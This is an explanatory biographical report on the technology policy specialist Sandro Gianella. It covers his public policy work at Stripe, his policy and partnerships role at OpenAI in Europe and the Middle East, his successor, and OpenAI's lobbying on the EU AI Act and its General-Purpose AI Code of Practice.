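# Sandro Gianella: career in technology policy and work at OpenAI

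## Who is Sandro Gianella, and what did he do before OpenAI?

Sandro Gianella is a technology policy specialist at OpenAI, the American company that develops ChatGPT. He led its policy and partnerships work in Europe and the Middle East from mid-2023 until early 2026, then moved to its International Strategy and Operations team, though several speaker pages still list his old title. He was still at OpenAI in July 2026, according to Sleek's interview *OpenAI Behind the Scenes*. Earlier he spent at least five years at the payments company Stripe, where he built the team that deals with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). Before Stripe he worked on technology regulation at Google.

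Most of the public information about his early career comes from short speaker biographies. The fullest is on the website of Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki. The podcast page Billion Dollar Moves' *Sandro Gianella* has the same sentences, and the programme of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, IGF (2025), repeats them with small additions. The close wording suggests that all three use a single text, probably supplied by Gianella or his employer. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, and confirmation from other records matters.

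### What a public policy function does

A company's public policy team deals with governments, legislators and regulators. Much of the work is lobbying, which includes meeting officials and members of parliament, answering consultations and proposing wording for draft laws. The team also tells the company's engineers and lawyers which rules are coming. In a job advertisement titled *Public Affairs Manager*, Stripe describes a team that represents the company to governments and helps it adapt to policy changes. In another, *UK Public Policy & Government Relations Lead*, Stripe asks the successful candidate to plan advocacy with the product, sales and legal teams.

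Stripe handles online payments for other businesses, so it has reason to care how regulation affects both fraud and conversion, the share of shoppers who complete a purchase. For example, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires many online shoppers to prove who they are in two ways before a payment goes through, such as with a password and a fingerprint. This is legally known as strong customer authentication. Finextra, a financial technology news site, reported evidence that the rule was already cutting fraud. It also reported Visa's estimate that the checks had lowered conversion by 11% because people had to switch between apps at the checkout.

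Stripe first responded to the regulation by buying Touchtech Payments, a Dublin firm that builds authentication technology for banks, in April 2019. John Collison, Stripe's co-founder and president, said at the time that "people are sleepwalking into" the regulation (Fortune, 2019).

When the European Commission proposed to replace PSD2, Stripe's policy team responded with a position paper, *Strengthening competition and innovation in European payments*, which is in the Bundestag lobby register and goes through the draft law article by article. Stripe asked legislators to keep a clause allowing both proofs of identity to come from the same category. It wanted regulators to accept behavioural biometrics (patterns in how a person acts, as opposed to a fingerprint) as one of the two proofs. It also asked for a higher exemption for small payments, to reflect inflation, and for finer steps in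 the scheme that lets providers with low fraud rates skip the check on payments of up to €500. More generally, Stripe argued that the law should set a permitted rate of fraud and let companies choose the tools.

That argument has some merit, since a law that prescribes a technique can remain in force after the technique is obsolete. It also suits Stripe, which sells fraud detection based on machine learning. The paper doesn't mention that regulators would learn a company had missed a target for fraud rates only after customers had lost money.

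In the same paper, Stripe asked for direct access to SEPA, the system for euro transfers, and named the directive that legislators would need to amend. Stripe and similar firms had to connect through a partner bank, so they could not offer instant transfers if the bank did not. The Bundestag lobby register's *Stärkere Harmonisierung im digitalen Binnenmarkt durch die PSD3/PSR* (2025) records that Stripe registered this lobbying project on 26 June 2024. Gianella had left about a year earlier, so he did not draft the paper, but it illustrates the kind of work he did.

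### Education, early work and Google

Gianella earned an honours bachelor's degree in international relations at the University of Toronto and a master's in public policy at the Hertie School in Berlin, then called the Hertie School of Governance. The source for both degrees is his Slush biography, which doesn't give graduation years.

His first listed work was on the G7 and the G20, forums where the governments of large economies coordinate policy. He was a lead analyst for the G20 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals who follow G20 meetings and publish analysis of them. The group is based at the University of Toronto, so he may well have joined as a student there, although no source confirms it. He did similar work for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party. According to its *G20 in Brazil*, the foundation has offices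 in almost all G20 countries and uses them to follow how the negotiations treat human rights, democracy and the energy transition. The biographies mention both posts in a single phrase, so it is hard to tell what he did at each.

Gianella's Twitter profile, as copied in upcarta's *Sandro Gianella*, lists the Canadian Foreign Service among his former employers. The Org's *Sandro Gianella*, a page on a site that collects company organisation charts, lists Global Affairs Canada, the ministry that includes the foreign service. His Slush biography mentions neither. Without a job title or year, these listings could refer to anything from a student placement to a diplomatic posting.

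The available sources have the least detail about Gianella's time at Google, where he moved from intergovernmental politics into the technology industry. Slush says only that he "worked on technology regulation", and The Org groups Google with other employers under public policy and government relations. Neither gives a title, country or date. The biographies list Google before Stripe, so he had probably left by early 2018 at the latest.

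### Fellowships

His biographies name three fellowships, and an organiser's own list confirms one of them. *Transatlantic Digital Debates (TDD)* (2025), published by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, lists Gianella as a 2018 fellow. GPPi ran the programme for five rounds between 2016 and 2022, with funding from the German federal government. Each round brought together 18 young Germans and Americans from government, business, research, the media and civil society for workshops on subjects such as platform regulation, data protection and antitrust.

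The biographies are the only source for the other two. The first is the Young Leaders programme of Atlantik-Brücke, an association that promotes German-American ties. According to Atlantik-Brücke's *Young Leaders Program*, participants attend a six-day conference and then join a permanent alumni network. The second is the Internet Leadership Academy of the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford.

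Gianella also advises growing European companies on regulation as a member of the expert network of Atomico, a venture capital firm. According to the IGF biography, he is also a limited partner (an investor without a management role) in Common Magic, a small venture fund.

### Building Stripe's policy team

At Stripe, Gianella was Head of Public Policy for EMEA. According to his speaker page for the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, he "built and led" the company's public policy and government relations team in the region. The team dealt with policymakers and regulators in the EU, the United Kingdom, and the Middle East and North Africa on issues involving both financial and technology policy.

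The best estimate is that Gianella started the job in 2017 or very early 2018. The World Government Summit's page for 2023 credits him with "5+ years" at the head of the team, but the summit used the same text in 2022. If the text was written for the 2022 event, he started no later than 2017. If it was written for the 2023 event, he could have started as late as February 2018. Stripe's lobbying records fit either date. LobbyFacts' *Stripe, Inc* page, which is built on official EU data, shows that the company joined the EU's register of lobbyists on 19 February 2018. A week later it discussed PSD2 and the Commission's plan for financial technology with a member of the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission vice-president then in charge of financial stability, so a policy team was evidently at work by then.

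Stripe's lobbying operation was modest. For 2023, the year Gianella left, the company declared EU lobbying costs of between €300,000 and €399,999 and six people doing the work of about two full-time lobbyists. In Germany, it declared spending of between €50,001 and €60,000 for 2022, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Stripe Deutschland GmbH* (2023). LobbyFacts lists 29 meetings with senior Commission officials from February 2018 to September 2023, though some entries appear to be duplicates. The meetings were mainly about payments and start-up policy. Artificial intelligence comes up once, in an October 2022 meeting with a member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy. Stripe also included "AI regulation" among the EU files it followed.

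Gianella's name appears in neither the EU nor the German entry. Its absence from the EU entry means little, because that register withholds the names of the people in charge on data protection grounds. But without his name, there is no way to tell which of those meetings he attended.

On 15 February 2023, Gianella sat on a panel at the World Government Summit in Dubai about payments as a building block of government services. The other speakers included Praveena Rai, chief operating officer of the National Payments Corporation of India; Jayesh Patel, chief executive of Wio Bank; and Saif AlDhaheri, an assistant governor whose duties covered financial infrastructure. Another version of the summit's page lists the session under 2022, but 2023 is more likely because the 2023 listing marks both the hall and the forum with "'23".

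### The survey of European start-ups

Gianella's most visible advocacy at Stripe was a survey of start-ups. He opened a Twitter thread on 4 July 2022, preserved by upcarta, by saying that it "should be much easier to start and scale an online business across Europe". He wrote that Stripe had spoken to 200 start-ups about what held them back. Patrick Collison, Stripe's other founder, shared the thread the next day and called the findings interesting (Collison, 2022).

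The study behind the thread is Stripe's *European Tech Voices* (2022), for which the company hired the research agency B2B International. The agency's work had two stages, which Silicon Republic's *Regulatory friction is biggest threat to European start-ups, Stripe survey says* (2022) set out: one-hour interviews with 10 Stripe users in January and February 2022, then an online questionnaire that 172 users completed in March and April. That makes about 180 companies, which Stripe called "nearly 200" and Gianella rounded up. Silicon Republic and Gerhardt (2022), in *Study*, a report for the German site Startbase, published these results:

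| What the start-ups answered | Share |
|---|---|
| Policymaking favours established companies | 83% |
| Time spent on compliance has increased | 79% |
| Talent and education are an advantage of Europe | 73% |
| Closeness to several markets is an advantage | 56% |
| Compliance time is the greatest threat to the business | 53% |
| Harmonised laws would let the company sell in more markets | about 50% |
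| Current regulation suits large companies, not start-ups | 47% |
| Regulation is outdated for a digital economy | 35% |
| The company considered starting up outside Europe | about 33% |
| Policymakers understand the reality of small companies | 12% |

These numbers describe the opinions of Stripe's customers, so they leave out firms that used a rival or gave up before taking a payment. If the percentages refer to the online questionnaire, the 12% who felt understood by policymakers come to about 21 companies. The reported rise in compliance time comes from founders' recollections, not measurements, and founders who considered moving to another continent did not necessarily move. The survey is decent evidence that this group found compliance a burden, but opinions cannot show how much that burden slowed Europe's growth.

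The most useful finding, which got less attention than the percentages, was that the start-ups complained less about particular laws than about how authorities applied them. Their main example was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which they said lacked clear guidance and consistent enforcement across borders. This supports making rules easier to follow and more alike from country to country much more than it supports having fewer of them. Gianella's requests in the thread were fairly close to this finding. He asked for single contact points for businesses across the EU, digital government procedures, harmonised rules, and the use of data to find where companies get stuck, and he offered Stripe's help.

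It is unclear how large a part he had in the study. He wrote "we" in the thread, but the Stripe manager quoted in Irish broadcaster RTÉ's article on the results, *'Regulatory friction' hampering European startup growth, research suggests*, was Matt Henderson, from the business side.

Policy teams use surveys like this in lobbying. Ireland's register of lobbying, Lobbying.ie, lists twelve emails in which Stripe summarised its research on Irish and European start-ups for four ministerial advisers, three members of the Irish parliament and five members of the European Parliament. Two video meetings followed. The entry doesn't include the title of the research or Gianella's name, so the link to *European Tech Voices* is only probable. Stripe had used a survey this way before. *Cutting red tape could unlock €100bn economic opportunity*, in The Irish Times, covered that earlier survey of more than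 500 business leaders, which had much the same message. Stripe was still citing *European Tech Voices* in its 2024 payments paper, in support of uniform rules.

By then Gianella was at OpenAI. Sam Hinton-Smith, who had joined Stripe in 2019, later became responsible for Gianella's former region. According to Point Zero Forum's *Sam Hinton-Smith*, he heads Stripe's public policy work in both EMEA and Asia-Pacific.

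## What did Gianella's policy post at OpenAI cover, and who holds it now?

In mid-2023, Gianella began a job at OpenAI that combined policy and partnerships. The policy half resembled his work at Stripe, while the partnerships half involved agreements with governments and other institutions, for example to bring ChatGPT into schools. He held the post for about two and a half years. Tom Duff Gordon now leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, under a different title and covering a slightly different set of countries.

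### Title and region

The region Gianella covered grew while he held the job. According to his 2023 biography for Slush, he led policy and partnerships "in Europe". When he signed up to the German parliament's lobby register on 12 April 2024, his entry listed him as head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East. Two biographies from June 2025 add Central Asia.

Those two biographies give him different titles. AIDAQ, an event in Berlin, listed him as Director of Policy and Partnerships for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. The IGF called him Head of Europe and Middle East Policy and Partnerships and mentioned Central Asia only in the text below that title. Both pages date from the same month, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a promotion.

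No source explains why OpenAI added Central Asia. Kazakhstan is a plausible reason, because OpenAI signed an education agreement there five months later. None of his OpenAI titles included Africa, although it was part of his region at Stripe and is part of his successor's region.

### Team and reporting line

OpenAI had very few people working on policy when Gianella arrived. Its global affairs team, which deals with governments worldwide, grew from three members at the start of 2023 to 35 in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*, which cites the Financial Times. The company wanted 50 by the end of that year. The Org describes Gianella as both building out and leading the policy function in Europe.

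The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* identifies Gianella's colleagues Martin Signoux as OpenAI's policy lead for Europe and Julie Lavet as working on the EU and partnerships. The article draws on documents released under Ireland's freedom of information law to describe how OpenAI approached the Department of Enterprise in autumn 2024. Company representatives met officials at a dinner in Galway in September and at a formal meeting in early October. They wanted to make the case for OpenAI's technology and find out how Ireland would enforce the EU's new AI rules.

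OpenAI also reports its lobbying to the Irish authorities. One return on Lobbying.ie, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)*, lists virtual meetings with public officials on 13 January and 18 March.

None of these sources states who reported to whom. The best evidence about Gianella's superior is the advertisement for his successor, which places the job under the vice president of global affairs. Chris Lehane, a former political adviser in the Clinton White House, runs global affairs at OpenAI, so Gianella probably reported to him by the time he left the post.

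### The German lobby register

Germany requires companies that lobby its parliament or federal government to register and declare what they spend. OpenAI's entry in the lobby register began in April 2024, when Gianella registered as an individual, with OpenAI as his company, and listed science, research and technology as his only field of interest.

The company later took over the entry. The Bundestag's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025), the version of 2 December 2025, lists four lobbyists: Gianella, Lavet, Guido Brinkel and Philipp Mühl. Emma Redmond, an associate general counsel, is the company's legal representative. The entry covers 13 fields of interest, including copyright, data protection and press freedom, but only one legislative project, the EU AI Act. Gianella no longer appears in the Bundestag's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), the version of 5 August 2026. The three versions give these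 figures for Germany:

| Year covered | Declared spending | Full-time equivalents | Lobbyists named in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €1 to €10,000 | 0.10 | 1 (April 2024) |
| 2024 | €10,001 to €20,000 | 0.20 | 4 (December 2025) |
| 2025 | €180,001 to €190,000 | 0.25 | 6 (August 2026) |

A full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work, so 0.20 is about one day a week for all of OpenAI's lobbyists together. The figure covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the German federal government, so it would exclude any work Gianella did in Brussels, Paris or Abu Dhabi. The register therefore confirms that he lobbied for OpenAI in Germany but gives little indication of the size of his job.

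OpenAI's declared spending rose at least ninefold in 2025 while staff time hardly changed, so most of the new money probably went to something other than its own employees, possibly outside lobbyists. According to the 2025 version, the company did all its lobbying itself, but according to the 2026 version, it also commissions third parties.

At least one agency was already working for OpenAI before then. In the Bundestag's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025), the agency GC Germany reports contacting members of parliament, their staff and ministry officials on OpenAI's behalf. It first declared the project in October 2024. Philipp Mühl was one of the two people it assigned in October 2025. Five weeks later, OpenAI listed him as one of its own four lobbyists. He may have changed employers in between. If he did not, OpenAI's list included an agency lobbyist,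 and its statement that it did all the work itself was wrong.

A separate EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the EU institutions. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used it to estimate that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. These totals are for the whole industry and don't show OpenAI's share, but they indicate the scale of lobbying in Brussels, where the EU negotiated the AI Act, during the years Gianella held his post.

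### What "partnerships" meant

Gianella's biographies don't explain what "partnerships" in his title means, but three agreements from 2025 in the countries he covered give a good idea. OpenAI announced the first two and the Kazakh government announced the third, and none of the announcements names Gianella. His team may well have helped to arrange the agreements, but this evidence doesn't show that he negotiated any of them.

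**Estonia.** OpenAI (2025) announced on 25 February that it would work with the Estonian government to give all secondary school students and teachers access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions. The rollout would start with the 10th and 11th grades by September. THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025) reported that this first stage would cover 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. OpenAI also promised technical support and help with custom versions of ChatGPT for tasks such as lesson planning.

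The access was part of AI Leap, a national programme that the Estonian state runs with private partners. The government was more cautious than OpenAI about how far the deal had got. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* says only that negotiations "have begun" with two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that Estonia had also approached Mistral, a French developer, but found its product wasn't ready. She added that Estonia would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria.

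The government required OpenAI and Google, which also joined the programme, to sign agreements not to train their language models on student data and to keep the programme's data in agreed data centres. These terms give students some privacy protection but do less to prevent dependence on a foreign supplier, since teachers who build lessons around one company's product may find it hard to switch, even if a suitable European model appears.

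By January 2026, ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in Estonia, according to OpenAI (2026). This total includes public universities, so it can't be compared directly with the 23,000 people planned for the first stage in schools. It also measures access, which is much easier to provide than better learning. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study that will follow 20,000 students over time and could provide evidence about learning, although OpenAI has an interest in the result.

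**The United Arab Emirates.** The second agreement was about infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published in May 2025, announced a data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The partners were the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

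This was the first agreement under OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build AI capacity in their own countries in coordination with the US government. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the first phase. The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States. OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the agreement possible. The only company executive it named was Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who was about to tour Asia to seek similar deals. A project this large and politically important was probably settled well above the level of a regional policy head.

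OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". What this meant in practice is unclear, because people there could already use ChatGPT. OpenAI promised access in the announcement but didn't mention free subscriptions.

**Kazakhstan.** The third agreement, from November 2025, was again about education. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* promises at least 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences a year for educators and staff over three years. This probably means that the same number of licences will be renewed each year, covering about 165,000 people at a time, not 495,000.

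Two Kazakh ministries signed the memorandum in Washington with OpenAI, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom and the financial group Freedom Holding. The government didn't say in its announcement who pays. It quoted Kevin Mills, who leads OpenAI's sales efforts for education and government programmes. His involvement shows how close partnerships are to ordinary selling, because a ministry can be both a regulator that OpenAI wants to persuade and a customer for a very large order.

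In January 2026 OpenAI grouped agreements like these into a new part of OpenAI for Countries, called Education for Countries. Seven of the eight members of its first cohort were in the region Gianella covered: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, the UAE and Italy's conference of university rectors. The eighth was Trinidad and Tobago.

### The handover in 2026

The main account of Gianella's move comes from a trade site that quoted his LinkedIn posts. He announced that he would change roles within OpenAI, worked with Lehane on the search for a successor, and moved in early 2026. The German register fits this timing, since it still listed him as an OpenAI lobbyist in December 2025 but no longer did by August 2026.

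The job that OpenAI advertised was a senior one. In OpenAI's *Head of EMEA, Global Affairs*, the company asked for at least 15 years of experience and existing relationships with EU institutions and national governments. The successful candidate would work in London or remotely from Brussels and would:

- set the strategy for the region and lead policy staff in several countries
- build relationships with heads of state, ministers and regulators, and try to shape legislation
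- advise OpenAI's executives on political risk
- run campaigns and partnerships with governments, universities, companies and civil society
- represent OpenAI at summits and other public events

This is the most detailed public description of the post, but it describes what OpenAI wanted from it next. Gianella's role may have been smaller, especially in 2023, when there was hardly a team to lead.

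According to the advertisement, the new head would also "support" OpenAI for Countries, which suggests that somebody else would run it. OpenAI had hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to work on the programme from London, as eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* reported. Osborne therefore now handles some of the highest-level work with governments in Gianella's old region, though he does not hold the regional policy post.

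OpenAI then filled two regional jobs with easily confused titles within about a month. On 22 April 2026, it named Emmanuel Marill its first managing director for EMEA, responsible for the business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026) describes him as OpenAI's top executive in the region, based in Paris and tasked with guiding its expansion. He had done a similar job at Airbnb, where he also covered Australia and New Zealand, according to exchange4media's *Emmanuel Marill joins OpenAI as Managing Director for EMEA*. Marill did not replace Gianella, because the OpenAI post was new.

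Gianella's successor on policy is Tom Duff Gordon, who became Vice President and Head of EMEA Policy in May 2026. In a LinkedIn post quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy*, he wrote that AI would "radically reshape economies, markets, and societies" and that policy had to keep pace. By August he was one of OpenAI's six registered lobbyists in Germany, alongside Lavet, Brinkel, Signoux, Jakob Kucharzcyk and Rafaela Nicolazzi. Besides the AI Act, OpenAI had by then added a second German project, a proposal for a national AI safety institute.

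His title differs from the advertised one, but the duties and region match closely enough that he almost certainly got that job. If OpenAI kept the structure in the advertisement, he reports to global affairs and sits on the regional leadership team with Marill. He would then plan with the people responsible for sales but report to a different boss.

### Gianella's present role

Gianella moved from policy to the business side. Sleek describes him as a senior member of the International Strategy and Operations team, who helps to expand OpenAI's products and organisation across global markets. According to a job advertisement for OpenAI's *International Strategy & Operations Lead*, the team supports the growth and management of the business outside the United States. It collects information on how each market is doing, passes on what regional managers need and recommends plans to the company's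 leadership.

Oliver Jay leads this work. He describes himself in Stage 2 Capital's *Oliver Jay* as leading OpenAI's international strategy and operations, and INSEAD's *Oliver Jay* gives his title as Managing Director, OpenAI International. His background is in sales and expansion, and he was the first chief revenue officer of Asana, which makes work-management software. Gianella's knowledge of governments is presumably still useful there, since regulation affects where and how OpenAI can sell its products. But Gianella's new team exists to help the business grow, which is relevant to how much weight to give his recent public comments about AI.

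Outside OpenAI, Gianella's activities include an executive MBA and investing in start-ups. He is a limited partner in Common Magic, a single-manager venture fund that backs founders whose products are built around a community of users.

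## What did OpenAI do on the EU AI Act during Gianella's tenure?

Before Gianella arrived, OpenAI lobbied to keep its models out of the AI Act's strictest category. During his tenure it took part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, agreed to sign it, and then asked the EU to simplify its digital rules. He led the company's European policy work throughout, but the only evidence of his personal work on the Act is two conference panels and an entry in the German lobby register.

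### What the Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans some practices, such as harmful social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, but providers must manage the risks, check for bias and prepare detailed documentation before they put a system on the market. It imposes light duties on most other systems, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

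General-purpose AI models don't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore gives their developers separate duties, which OpenAI listed in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). Developers must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy on copyright and summarise the content used for training. If a model poses "systemic risks", its developer must also evaluate and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The technical threshold for such models is 10²⁵ calculations during training.

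The rules apply in stages. The primer gives the original timetable, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, adds the dates for enforcement:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on new general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

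Most high-risk rules were due in August 2026. Negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move several of those deadlines to late 2027 and 2028, according to TechStory, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The duties on OpenAI's new models therefore applied for only about the last six months of Gianella's tenure, and nobody could enforce them until after he had left the post. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and more than 30 companies received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency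 measures*, 2026).

### What Gianella inherited

OpenAI's early lobbying became public on 20 June 2023, around the time Gianella joined, when TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo used documents that the Commission had released under freedom of information rules.

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper. Its main argument was that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company also asked legislators to:

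- drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work
- let developers make safety updates quickly, without first going through a long official assessment
- exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check

The European Parliament left the disputed amendment out of the position it adopted in June 2023. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. That position was not the final law. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

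OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. That reply explains why OpenAI wrote the paper but doesn't address the complaint about what the company asked for in it. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He objected that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them a legal minimum.

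OpenAI's argument about classification was nevertheless fairly good. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, and a company that screens job applicants with it is better placed to check that use. But only the developer knows how it trained the model and can correct faults in it, so rules only for companies that use the model would leave a large gap. The separate duties on developers fill part of it. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making these models a category of their own.

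OpenAI's argument about realistic text and images was weaker. It said that legislators could rely on the Act's rules for labelling AI-generated content instead of classing the systems as high-risk. It has been consistent on this, backing a second EU code, on labelling, in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). But it also acknowledged there that people can strip out the identifying data and that watermarks can degrade, so labelling deals with only part of the problem.

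Gianella was still at Stripe when OpenAI sent the white paper. The last meeting with officials that TIME describes, on 31 March 2023, also took place before he joined, so he inherited OpenAI's position on the Act.

### The final negotiations of 2023

Gianella joined OpenAI as the Parliament, the Commission and the national governments began to negotiate the final text. One of the hardest subjects was foundation models, as large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT-4, were then called. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had not addressed them precisely, and the dispute over them nearly prevented an agreement, as Genna explained in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024). In early December, negotiators agreed on controls for tools such as ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023), and two days later they announced a deal on the full Act (Meyer, *A lot of people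 aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, 2023).

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published the most detailed criticism of the lobbying in this period, *Byte by byte*, while the talks were still going on. It found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, about two-thirds of them with industry. The group argued that large technology companies had used this access to weaken the rules on foundation models.

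The imbalance is large enough to be a concern, because officials who hear mostly from companies are likely to understand the burdens of a rule better than the harm it could prevent. But the number of meetings doesn't measure how much influence companies had, and some of the strongest opposition came from governments with their own reasons. France wanted to protect Mistral, a new French developer, and reportedly joined Germany and Italy in opposing any regulation of foundation models.

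There is much less evidence about OpenAI specifically. It had seven registered meetings with members of the Parliament in 2023, four of them in March, before Gianella joined. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, recalled that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT's capabilities, assured her that it was doing all it could on safety and asked for "flexibility". The position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from the final negotiations are from Google, Microsoft and Meta, so they show what large developers wanted but not what OpenAI, let alone Gianella, asked for in those months.

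Corporate Europe Observatory also warned that the Act would have "no teeth left". This was too pessimistic, because the final law imposes duties on every developer of general-purpose models and fines for breaching them. The group's concern about outside checks was better founded. In October 2023, negotiators were considering regular independent audits of the most capable models. The duties OpenAI lists in its primer include evaluations of such models but no regular independent audits.

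Gianella's one documented appearance from this period was at the Slush conference in late 2023, on a panel with Peter Sarlin, head of the Finnish company Silo AI, and Luis Viegas Cardoso, a digital adviser at the European Commission. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review moderated. According to *Policymakers x Founders* (Pitkälä, 2023), the panel discussed the risk that a badly written Act would burden small companies and the risk that having no rules would create uncertainty and put off investors. The panel also discussed OpenAI's "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in stages so that more people can join the debate about how to govern them.

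These notes were generated automatically and don't show who made each point. Gianella was OpenAI's only representative, so he may well have explained its approach, but any of the speakers could have expressed the views on regulation.

### Drafting and signing the Code

After the EU adopted the Act, companies turned to how it would work in practice, the stage covered by the German lobby register entry that Gianella opened in April 2024. In Lobbyregister's *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to establish innovative and competitive AI regulation in Germany and Europe, but doesn't specify what it asked for.

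In September 2024 OpenAI joined the AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments for companies preparing for the Act. It promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to identify its high-risk systems as far as feasible and to improve its staff's understanding of AI. A company preparing to comply with the Act would have needed to do most of this anyway.

The Code of Practice mattered more because the Act only outlines the duties on general-purpose models. The Code covers transparency, copyright and systemic risk. *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) explained that signatories agree, for example, to set up internal frameworks for monitoring risks. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Axios (2025) reported that the Commission said signing would reduce the administrative burden.

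OpenAI took part in the drafting alongside other companies, experts and civil society groups. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *General Purpose AI* that many people were unhappy with the process early on. The final text was due in May 2025 but appeared in July. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which changes it sought, so it is impossible to compare its requests with the final text the way TIME could for the white paper.

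In June 2025, with the Code nearly finished, Gianella spoke on a 40-minute panel titled "GPAI Code of Practice & Systemic Risk" at the AIDAQ event in Berlin. The programme shows that he represented OpenAI in public on this subject but doesn't record his views. OpenAI's main public statements on the Act don't name him, and a brief search of Euractiv, Handelsblatt and Tagesspiegel turned up no comment by him on it. Politico's coverage and the Commission's meeting records may contain more.

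OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025 that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, it said it would sign only if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the current version. OpenAI was the second leading developer to commit, after Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* later listed it among the signatories, along with Amazon, Anthropic and Google.

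OpenAI gave two main reasons for signing the Code: signing showed its commitment to providing safe and accessible AI in Europe, and the Code reinforced measures it already had. Its examples included the Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, and the system cards it publishes with major models. OpenAI also said this work had helped shape the Code.

A sceptic could take that last claim as evidence of lobbying success. Axios noted at the time that a company's decision to sign might indicate how much influence it had over the regulators. Alternatively, the drafters may have adopted good existing practices, which is a sensible way to write a technical code. Both may be true. Signing was probably less of a burden for OpenAI than it would have been for a developer without such procedures. It also partly answers Leufer's 2023 objection, because OpenAI accepted a common standard based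 partly on its own promises. But the Code is voluntary, so it is not quite the legal minimum he had in mind.

OpenAI also used the announcement to promote its business. It said that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe and that it was time to "flip the script". On the same day it launched the European part of OpenAI for Countries, which included offers on data centres, education and funds for start-ups.

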